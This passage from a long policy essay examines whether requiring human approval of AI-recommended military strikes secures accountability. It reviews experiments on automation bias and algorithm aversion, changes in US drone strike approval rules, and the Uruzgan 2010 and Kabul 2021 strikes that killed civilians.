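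The story's author reminds commanders, "You can say no." That right is worth little if officers who use it lose their posts. Refusing can also lead to deaths, since a launcher that a commander spares in the morning may be used to kill people in the afternoon. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, argues that abstaining does not make leaders innocent of harm they could have foreseen and avoided. Superiors may therefore reasonably ask why an officer refused. But they should question some approvals too, because if they question only refusals, the safe choice for the officer is to approve everything.

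A log that shows only who approved an attack would identify someone to blame but give little basis for judging whether the blame was fair. It should also show what was on the screen, how long the approver had to decide, which software version was running, and how often that approver had refused before. The Cove's article proposes a similar record, covering the AI model, its confidence, the checks people made, and any doubts about its training data.

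### Objections to final approval

One objection is that approval will become a formality. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much "in the loop" as someone who studies the target. DiNapoli would drop that phrase and regulate people and machines as one hybrid system. Even C-RAM is a doubtful model, because a former operator said that the human's limited role in it "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to".

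Scharre's answer is to train operators to exercise judgement, in a culture that holds them responsible for doing so. Without this, he writes, there will be a human in the loop "in name only". Experiments, covered in a later section, can partly show whether training is enough. But training would not address a related worry. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect AI to direct teams of people in important kinds of warfare. They call such teams minotaurs, after the monster with a bull's head on a human body. If software decides which targets approvers see, and how quickly, it already directs much of their work. Armed forces could partly prevent this by letting approvers pause the queue of targets and look for information elsewhere.

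Another objection is that approvers will take the blame for other people's failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), drawing on well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary of her argument by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone protects the technological system by absorbing the blame.

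DiNapoli applies the idea to the collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, which killed ten sailors. Steering control had moved to another console without the crew realising. The US Navy blamed complacency and overconfidence, and charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. Federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. According to press reports that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences.

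This is a strong objection to a system that records only the approver's decision. Supporters can reply that tracing is also meant to lead investigators to designers and suppliers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A full log would help approvers prove that they had been misled. But armed forces usually investigate themselves, and they may find it easier to punish a captain than to admit that they bought a bad system.

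A third objection, which Sparrow also raised, is that an enemy without the rule will be faster. For many attacks the delay hardly matters, since the software still does the searching, tracking and steering, and the person only authorises the target. Jamming is a harder problem, because it can cut the link to the person who must give approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest military case for letting weapons act alone, but adds that an unintended attack is most dangerous when communications are lost, because nobody can stop it. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed. That concern is a good reason for both sides to accept limits, but not much reason for one side to slow down alone.

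Scharre's chess comparison could also weaken the case for human approval. He conceded in 2016 that a human partner added nothing, and might do harm, when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. He expected that as computers improved, people would eventually add nothing however long they had. If targeting software improves in the same way, approvers may reject more good recommendations than bad ones, or let the enemy escape and kill again. Supporters could then no longer defend approval by saying that it prevents mistakes. They would have to argue that some decisions to kill require a moral judgement that software cannot make, or that having someone to answer for each attack is worth some loss of accuracy. The argument about accountability would be much harder to make if the loss of accuracy led to more civilian deaths.

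Finally, whoever activates the weapon might be held accountable. Some writers think that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to use an autonomous weapon, even if nobody approves the later attacks. Deveraux (2026) similarly urges the Pentagon to define the judgement it expects throughout an engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation. DiNapoli considers control meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes, even if that person cannot intervene. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that existing moral ideas about war are enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

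The person who activates the weapon would have to know a great deal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before launch: the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it could operate lawfully in that place, how much supervision it needed, whether anyone could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well trained its operators were. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can reliably assess all of this. Approval at activation may be enough for a gun that defends a ship from missiles on the open sea, but it is much less convincing for a drone that circles a town for hours, because the streets may have filled with people since the launch.

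### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck at the edge of a village. Software labels the truck a missile launcher, with a confidence of 0.94, and proposes a strike by a second drone. A captain has ninety seconds to decide. Her screen shows the video, the nearest houses and a warning that the software was trained on few images of this region. She consults a legal officer and approves the strike. Four minutes later, the second drone destroys the truck, which was carrying pipes, and kills the driver.

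Who should answer for his death depends on what went wrong. In Simpson and Müller's bridge example, the fault may lie with a driver whose truck exceeded the weight limit, a builder who put too much sand in the concrete, or an inspector who missed it. The table applies this approach to the strike and some variations on it.

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The video clearly showed pipes, and the captain had time to look | The captain, for carelessness |
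| The captain knew that the truck was civilian | The captain, for a war crime, and her commander if he should have known and failed to act |
| The captain had forty other targets that hour and could not study the video | The commander who set the pace |
| The video was too blurred to help, and the software failed in conditions that its maker had promised it could handle | The maker, and any officials who tested it carelessly |
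| The commander used the software where he knew it was unreliable, and did not warn the captain | The commander |
| The truck was a launcher, but a family stopped beside it after the approval, and jamming prevented a recall | Whoever allowed strikes to continue without a link, if the danger was foreseeable |
| The captain refused, but the truck was a launcher and later killed soldiers | The captain must explain her refusal, but deserves no blame if the evidence was weak |

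Without the captain, the first two cases would be failures of the software or of the officer who activated it. In those cases, her approval adds a person who could have prevented the death. In the third case, requiring her approval means the army might wrongly punish her, and only a record of her workload would protect her.

In the hardest case, everyone does their job. The maker meets the required standard, the commander uses the software as intended, and the captain studies a video in which the pipes look exactly like missile tubes. She can tell an inquiry what she saw and why she believed it, and the army can compensate the driver's family. But her mistake was reasonable, and nobody deserves punishment for the driver's death.

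## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

The captain's approval protects the truck driver only if people in her position notice when the software is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, such as by approving a mistaken attack, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, which can let real targets escape.

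### Following wrong advice

The most worrying results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which 135 students, and then 423 American adults online, played the part of a drone operator. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After receiving a robot's assessment, the participant could change the answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

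The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, the students changed their answers 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. On those trials, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% among the online participants, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. If both groups were at first as accurate on these trials as on the rest, people who had been right kept their answer after the robot disagreed only about 47% of the time among the students and about 30% among the online participants.

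The robot's appearance made little difference, so an army cannot rely on a plain display to keep its operators sceptical. Online, people changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text.

Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real targeting. Participants never learned whether their earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Those who changed their answers had initially rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, against about 66 for those who kept theirs. Deferring to a machine can be reasonable when you barely remember the picture. The experiment is most relevant to approvers who cannot check the machine's advice, such as an officer looking at a blurred video.

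People deferred to advice much less in an experiment that let them check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

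In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to answer the question. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the gap, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but the cadets may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried. They had also volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians.

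In both groups, participants did not switch to correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is weak evidence of distrust because it appears to include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

### Distrusting or ignoring the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues, provides better evidence of distrust. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real system that recommends targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike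 when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. More detailed information closed the gap. He found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These participants are closer to real operators than students or cadets are. But comparing trust in a machine with trust in an officer does not show how often people catch a wrong target. Someone who approved 80% of the machine's bad proposals and 90% of the officer's would count as averse to the machine but would still let most of the mistakes through. Approving more strikes when given more information is also not clearly an improvement, unless the additional strikes are on the right targets. Soldiers in a study may also be more careful than a tired crew in a war. Reports of very short review times in Gaza, which a later section covers, are one reason to think so.

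In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 Australian trainee officers mostly ignored the machine's advice. They played a gunner who was protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger produced a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. The clips had correct labels, wrong labels or none, and the labels resembled those of real recognition software. Correct labels did not significantly improve the trainees' decisions to shoot or hold fire, and wrong ones did not significantly worsen them, even in a second round with blurred footage.

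Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. This protected them from the software's later mistakes, but it also meant that correct labels could not help them. One of the cameras had an odd shape, and the trainees often shot the person holding it. In clear footage with a wrong label, the researchers' model gives a 94% chance of the right decision when a stranger in uniform held a rifle, but only 32% when he held the camera. Correcting the label made no difference.

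The experiment may understate the influence of labels in combat. The trainees had plenty of time, only 27 of them saw the blurred footage, and the labels were wrong half the time, an error rate no army would knowingly accept. If a system made one mistake in fifty, its operators might trust it long enough to be misled.

Supporters of final approval also want a person to judge whether an attack is worth the harm, and a machine's advice can influence that judgement too. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a written dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended the option that would minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. About 48% of the cadets changed their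 answer, and the robot was as persuasive as the human.

When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. The dilemma had no correct answer, and there was no control group that reconsidered it without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, an approver whose moral judgement follows the latest recommendation provides little independent check.

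### What makes people check

Training probably helps, though none of these experiments randomly assigned soldiers to receive it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the West Point study, told Defense One (2026) that training against automation bias "could be effective". In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The evidence about experts is thin, since only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered the questions testing their knowledge of AI.

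*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so training cannot fully make up for a poor display.

Operators may also respond to what they are told about a system's reliability. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The civilians responded almost the same way in both cases. The experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random, so its accuracy was unrelated to the claim about testing. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. Believing such a claim is sensible if it is true, but dangerous if the manufacturer has exaggerated.

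A consistently reliable machine can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen two hundred correct proposals has little reason to study the next one closely.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues gave people a missile-planning task with software to help them. People used the software significantly more often under time pressure, though their way of solving the problem did not clearly change. Relying on software may be the best response to a heavy workload and is not in itself a bias, but it becomes risky if the operator has no time left to check the result.

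Designers can decide which parts of the work to leave to the operator. In an earlier project, described in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied how an operator should redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight when a new target appears. The US Navy expected a single strike to involve up to 128 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that software should find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because that is a long search with clear rules. Choosing the best of those missiles is different, because the operator may know something the software does not, such as a warning that another target will soon appear.

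The designers tested two versions of a display on 64 students with about an hour and a half of training. One version showed only missile data, and the other also highlighted suggested choices. The test showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve performance, so the designers kept automation of the final choice to a minimum. The experiment used printed sketches rather than a working console, so it is better evidence about which display to choose than about how a crew would behave in combat.

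Another remedy is to make operators decide before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues recommend giving people time to deliberate first, or showing advice only on request, and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. Their own results suggest that deciding first is not enough, because their participants chose an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still gave way when it disagreed. The cadets and civilians in the aircraft task also decided first, so neither experiment shows how much worse people would do if they saw the advice before deciding. In real targeting, operators usually see the software's proposal first, because it is what prompts them to look at a possible target.

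An army could still hide the software's label at first. The captain would watch the video and write down what she thought the vehicle was before learning that the software called it a missile launcher. This would take longer, but it would show investigators whether she had formed her own view. Explaining the software's advice is a less certain remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the designs that worked best made people verify advice independently. In that research, explanations could increase misplaced trust if they were too simple or too demanding.

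### How many errors survive review

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the wrong targets and reject 5% of the right ones. They stop 40 wrong attacks but let 60 go ahead, and the army loses 45 valid targets. These figures are invented, though the 40% catch rate lies between the 47% and 30% of right answers that Holbrook's two groups seem to have kept when the robot disagreed. The table varies only the catch rate.

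| Wrong targets caught | Targets approved | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Valid targets lost | Wrong share of approved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 95 | 45 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 935 | 80 | 45 | 8.6% |
| 40% | 915 | 60 | 45 | 6.6% |
| 80% | 875 | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 860 | 5 | 45 | 0.6% |

The share of approved attacks that are wrong is *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)], where *w* is the share of proposed attacks that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *r* is the share of right ones they reject.

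With a catch rate of 5%, reviewers reject right and wrong targets at the same rate. This has the same effect as cancelling fifty attacks at random, and a tenth of the remaining attacks are still wrong. Approval improves the list only if reviewers reject wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones, and it is a strong safeguard only if they catch most of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is a poor measure of this, because it falls only from 95% with the useless review to 86% with the excellent one.

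Better software makes review harder to justify. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, reviewers with the same habits would stop four wrong attacks and lose about 50 valid targets, or roughly twelve for each mistake prevented. If they also grew complacent and caught only 10% of the errors, they would stop just one. Even with no review, this software would lead to 10 wrong attacks, far fewer than the 60 that survive review of the worse software. An army that wants to spare civilians may therefore do more good by improving the software than by adding an approver, as long as it does not then attack many more targets.

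That condition may not hold. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI that finds fifty a day. His main concern is that armed forces will destroy far more even when every target is lawful, but finding more targets also multiplies mistakes. If a tenth of the targets were wrong in both cases and reviewers caught 40% of the errors, wrong attacks would rise from six a year to about 1,100.

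A second reviewer who also caught 40% would cut the 60 surviving errors to 36, but would wrongly reject about 43 more valid targets. These figures assume that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both look at the same blurred video with the same label, the second is likely to miss what the first missed. Reviewing 1,000 proposals once takes 25 hours of work at 90 seconds each, and almost 167 hours at ten minutes each.

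The calculation covers only the targets that appear on the screen. War on the Rocks (2026) describes how software can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. A reviewer can reject a bad proposal but cannot choose a better one that the software never displayed.

Armed forces could measure how many of a machine's errors their operators catch, instead of assuming a rate. During exercises, they could add proposals they know to be wrong to the queue, without telling operators which ones, and count how many the operators approve. They could repeat the test at different speeds and late in a shift, and then limit how many proposals each operator receives. Unlike these experiments, the test would involve soldiers using their own equipment.

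## American Predator and Reaper strikes

For more than twenty years, American drone crews have studied people on a screen and helped decide whether to kill them, a task that the students and cadets in the experiments only imitated. The Predator, which the US Air Force retired in 2018, and the larger Reaper are remotely piloted aircraft that carry cameras and missiles. Neither chooses its own targets, so a person has to approve every strike. The record of these strikes is therefore evidence of whether human approval is enough to prevent wrongful deaths or to make someone answer for them.

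### Who decides

A drone crew consists of a pilot, a camera operator and an intelligence analyst, who work at Air Force bases in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Other analysts, called screeners, watch the same video elsewhere and send the crew typed messages. If troops are on the ground, an air controller passes information between the crew and the troops' commander. The crew flies the aircraft and describes the scene, but someone else usually decides whether to attack. When troops need help, their commander decides, and may never see the video.

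According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, US Africa Command divides airstrikes into deliberate and defensive strikes. Deliberate strikes go through several levels of review, and military lawyers check the intelligence to judge whether the targets are lawful. Defensive strikes protect American or partner forces in imminent danger, and the regional command can usually authorise them without asking the White House.

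In both cases commanders must follow rules of engagement, which are orders about when and against whom troops may use force. These are often stricter than the law of war. To judge whether an attack would be proportionate, planners estimate the harm to civilians from the size of the blast, the buildings nearby and the number of people likely to be there. The estimate will not include people nobody has noticed, such as a child in a courtyard. The commander makes the decision with advice from a lawyer.

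According to a leaked government study described by CBS News, strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed the approval of seven decision makers, including the President, and a single objection stopped a strike. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group, and no other intelligence could contradict them.

### What presidents have required

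Since 2013 presidents have set special rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside "areas of active hostilities". In 2016 those areas were Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, according to Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture*.

President Obama's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) separated the choice of a target from the decision to fire. The Pentagon or the CIA first wrote a plan for its operations, which the President had to approve. It could then nominate a person whose activities posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. The nomination included a profile that had to mention gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. Lawyers and senior officials from several departments reviewed it. The head of the nominating agency could approve the killing only if the heads of the other departments all agreed and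 the President knew about it. The agency head could not delegate that decision. If the department heads disagreed or the target was American, the President decided.

That approval could stand for months, subject to an annual review. Before firing, the agency also needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, and it had to judge that capture was not feasible. The President's approval of a plan or a name was not the final approval that supporters of a hybrid system want, because someone much lower in the hierarchy still had to decide, on the day of the strike, whether the man on the screen was the target.

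President Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies now proposed "operating principles" for a whole campaign, including how far down the hierarchy strikes could be approved. The President still had to approve attacks on a new terrorist group. But the test of a continuing threat now applied to the group rather than the individual, and a proposal did not have to distinguish named targets from others. The rules still required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. The ACLU concluded in *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* that agency heads now had primary responsibility for proposing and carrying out these operations.

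President Biden took much of that power back in 2022. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required him to personally approve a plan for each country and every name on the list. A strike on anyone else needed a "variance", which he also had to approve. There were two large exceptions. He could approve variances in advance as part of a country plan, and the rules did not stop agencies from defending American or allied forces against attack.

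In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that loosened these controls. Officials told CBS News that it widened the range of people commanders could target. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that senior officers no longer needed White House approval to strike people the government had already designated as terrorists. Hegseth signed the directive at a meeting with Africa Command, and CBS News could not establish whether other commands had received it. A senior Pentagon official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. That month the administration also dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and Hegseth said he wanted no "roadblocks" to the President's orders.

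| Rules | Who approves the killing of a named person | Strikes on people whose names are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The head of the agency if all departments agree, otherwise the President | Possible if the President's approved plan allows them |
| 2017 | Whoever the approved operating principles specify | No separate treatment needed |
| 2022 | The President | The President must approve a variance |
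| 2025 | Senior commanders, if the government has already designated the target | Not public |

As of late 2026, the government appears not to have published the 2025 rules, so outsiders have to infer them from official statements. One clue comes from the attacks on boats that the administration accuses of carrying drugs, although it is unclear how many of those attacks involve drones. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strikes, Dec. 30, 2025* (2025) attributes that day's attacks to Hegseth's direction. On 30 November 2026, the military killed six people in the Caribbean, and the announcement, reproduced in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), attributed the attack to the direction of Southern Command, which runs U.S. military operations in Latin America. If the wording reflects who approved the attacks, approval has moved from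 a cabinet member to a military command.

People still approve the strikes, but fewer people have to agree, and most of them now answer to one another within the same chain of command. This differs from the change Sparrow predicted, in which software would take over the decision.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010 about a dozen American special operations soldiers were walking towards the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, to look for insurgents. A Predator, an AC-130 gunship and two Kiowa helicopters were there to protect them. Two vehicles some miles away flashed their lights. Six minutes later, at 5:14 a.m., the gunship's crew asked the soldiers what they wanted to do. The soldiers replied that their commander's "intent is to destroy the vehicles and the personnel", according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. Under American rules, the decision to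 order an airstrike belonged to the commander, an Army captain.

He did not order one at once. For three and a half hours, the Predator's crew in Nevada followed the convoy, which grew to three vehicles, while screeners in Florida watched the video. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a close reading of the official transcript on the blog Geographical Imaginations, describes how the crew handled the screeners' messages. At 5:34 the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the screeners also reported a possible weapon. The pilot passed this on immediately. The crew was much less receptive at 5:36, when the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and a minute later, when they wrote that the child was helping to load it.

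The captain could not see the convoy. Intercepted messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack him, and the Predator crew's reports led him to believe that the vehicles held only armed men on their way to join them. The Predator did not fire. A Kiowa helicopter attacked the convoy with missiles and rockets, and stopped when its crew noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, and the attack killed up to 23 of them and injured 12.

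Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator's crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless, and called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". A military spokesman described a narrower failure in Salon's *American drones at fault in killing of Afghan innocents* (2010), saying that the crew could see only the people in the back of the pickup truck and should have reported that there might be civilians in the closed cars. McHale also blamed two command posts, which should have analysed the crew's reports for the captain. The posts took about 12 hours after the attack to report that it had probably killed civilians.

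General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). These were administrative penalties, though the Los Angeles Times noted that a letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator's crew separately. The United States paid the injured and the families of the dead.

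The captain had hours to decide, far longer than the 90 seconds in The Cove's story, and investigators praised his patience. The extra time didn't help because the crew had removed most of the doubt from the description he relied on. He accepted wrong advice from colleagues, much as people in the experiments accepted it from software. Those colleagues had probably begun to look for evidence of the attack they expected.

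### Kabul, August 2021

Eleven years later, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul after a similar series of mistakes. An attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops on 26 August 2021, during the evacuation from Afghanistan, and the military expected another. On 29 August, a strike cell in Qatar, a team that directs air attacks, watched a car. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the team made a series of assumptions over eight hours. The operators came to believe that the car held Islamic State fighters and explosives, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

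The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him, three of his children, an adult cousin and five younger children. CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, listed their names and ages. Seven of the ten were minors, and the youngest, Hayat, was two.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had taken part in the operation. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. He also found evidence of a child at the site two minutes before the launch, as Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. Said warned against judging the team in hindsight, since he had "the luxury of time to review that data over weeks" and the team had hours, according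 to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

Said called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. He described the failure as "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved" (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). He recommended no discipline and left that decision to commanders. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one.

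The Pentagon kept the report secret, released a short summary and did not publicly name the officer who approved the launch. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, had publicly said in September that he was fully responsible for the strike, but he kept his command and no penalty followed. The officer who approved the launch never had to explain the decision to the Ahmadi family.

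Said also advised against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which he called "very unique" because of the threat and the short time available. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that the case raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. The Uruzgan case supports that criticism. The Americans there also feared an imminent attack, but they watched the convoy for hours and still discounted the evidence of children.

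### Attacking people because of what they do

In both cases, the Americans did not know whom they were about to kill. They inferred that their targets were enemies from behaviour such as flashing headlights or loading a car. Strikes on unidentified people whose behaviour seems to match that of militants are called "signature strikes". The CIA carried out many of them in Pakistan.

Attacking someone whose identity is unknown is not in itself unlawful. Soldiers rarely know the names of the enemies they shoot, and they can infer from a man's behaviour, such as firing a mortar, that he is an enemy. That inference is much weaker when the behaviour has innocent explanations, since farmers also carry rifles and travel in convoys. The 2013 rules gave only narrow examples of targets other than named people, such as car bombs and explosives stores, but allowed others if an approved plan covered them.

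The boat strikes rely on such inferences more openly. Latin Times reported that officials told members of Congress they often did not know who was on board, and that the campaign relied on intelligence linking vessels to drug-trafficking organisations. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials had said they "do not need to positively identify individuals" before attacking. She said in The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* that they only had to "prove a connection" to one of the gangs. Southern Command justified the attacks of 30 December 2025 by saying in its release that three boats had followed a known smuggling route and transferred drugs between them.

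The attack of 30 November 2026 was the 73rd that the government had disclosed. The announcement did not identify the six people killed in it. The Associated Press counted at least 246 people killed in the campaign and reported that the administration had offered little evidence that they were "narcoterrorists". It is very hard for anyone outside the government to prove a mistake when the dead are unidentified and the boat has sunk, whereas a journalist can later discover that a named target is still alive or that the missile killed someone else.

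Critics question the legal basis for the strikes as well as the standard of evidence. Harrison (2026) argues in *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder* that the President is ordering summary executions. If she is right that there is no war, even a perfectly identified smuggler would not be a lawful target, so better checking would not make the strikes lawful. Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues raise the same question about a named target in *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela* (2026), where they consider whether the American military committed murder when it killed the leader of a Venezuelan gang.

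Congress has tried to establish who approved at least one of the attacks. On 2 September 2025 the military struck a boat, then struck it again although the Pentagon knew there were survivors, Mascaro reported for the Associated Press. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley, not Hegseth, had ordered the second strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025). The armed services committees of both houses opened investigations. Lawmakers had an officer to question, as supporters of human approval hope for, but the campaign continued. Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could end it through the annual defence bill.

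### Strikes that the government does not admit

The CIA's campaign in Pakistan was covert, and for years the government would not officially confirm it, so nobody could publicly question the people who approved its strikes. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2010 that critics often accused the agency of killing civilians there with drones, and it described the military's harsh public report on Uruzgan as unusual. The CIA published nothing comparable about its own mistakes.

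Secrecy remains a problem in 2026. Sterman's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (2026) describes reports of new American drone strikes in Yemen, which officials deny. If the reports are true, a person presumably approved each attack, but a family that lost someone could not find out which government to complain to.

Under the 2013 presidential rules, an agency had 48 hours to tell the White House how many combatants it had killed or wounded and what other damage it had done, and it also had to notify Congress. The 2022 rules added a fuller report within seven days, covering the identities of the dead and any possible civilian casualties. The rules did not require anyone to tell the public or the victims' relatives. The 2013 and 2017 rules also state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so a family could not sue an agency for ignoring the "near certainty"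 test. The rules were secret, and the government released the 2013 version three years later, under pressure from an ACLU lawsuit.

### Why approval did not bring accountability

Human approval did some good in Uruzgan. The helicopter's crew stopped firing when they realized that the people below included women and children, which may have saved some of the survivors. An autonomous weapon that had classified the convoy as hostile might have continued. McHale could also reconstruct who had told the captain what, because the military had recorded the drone crew's conversations. His findings led to penalties for senior officers as well as junior ones, so the blame did not fall only on the operators closest to the strike.

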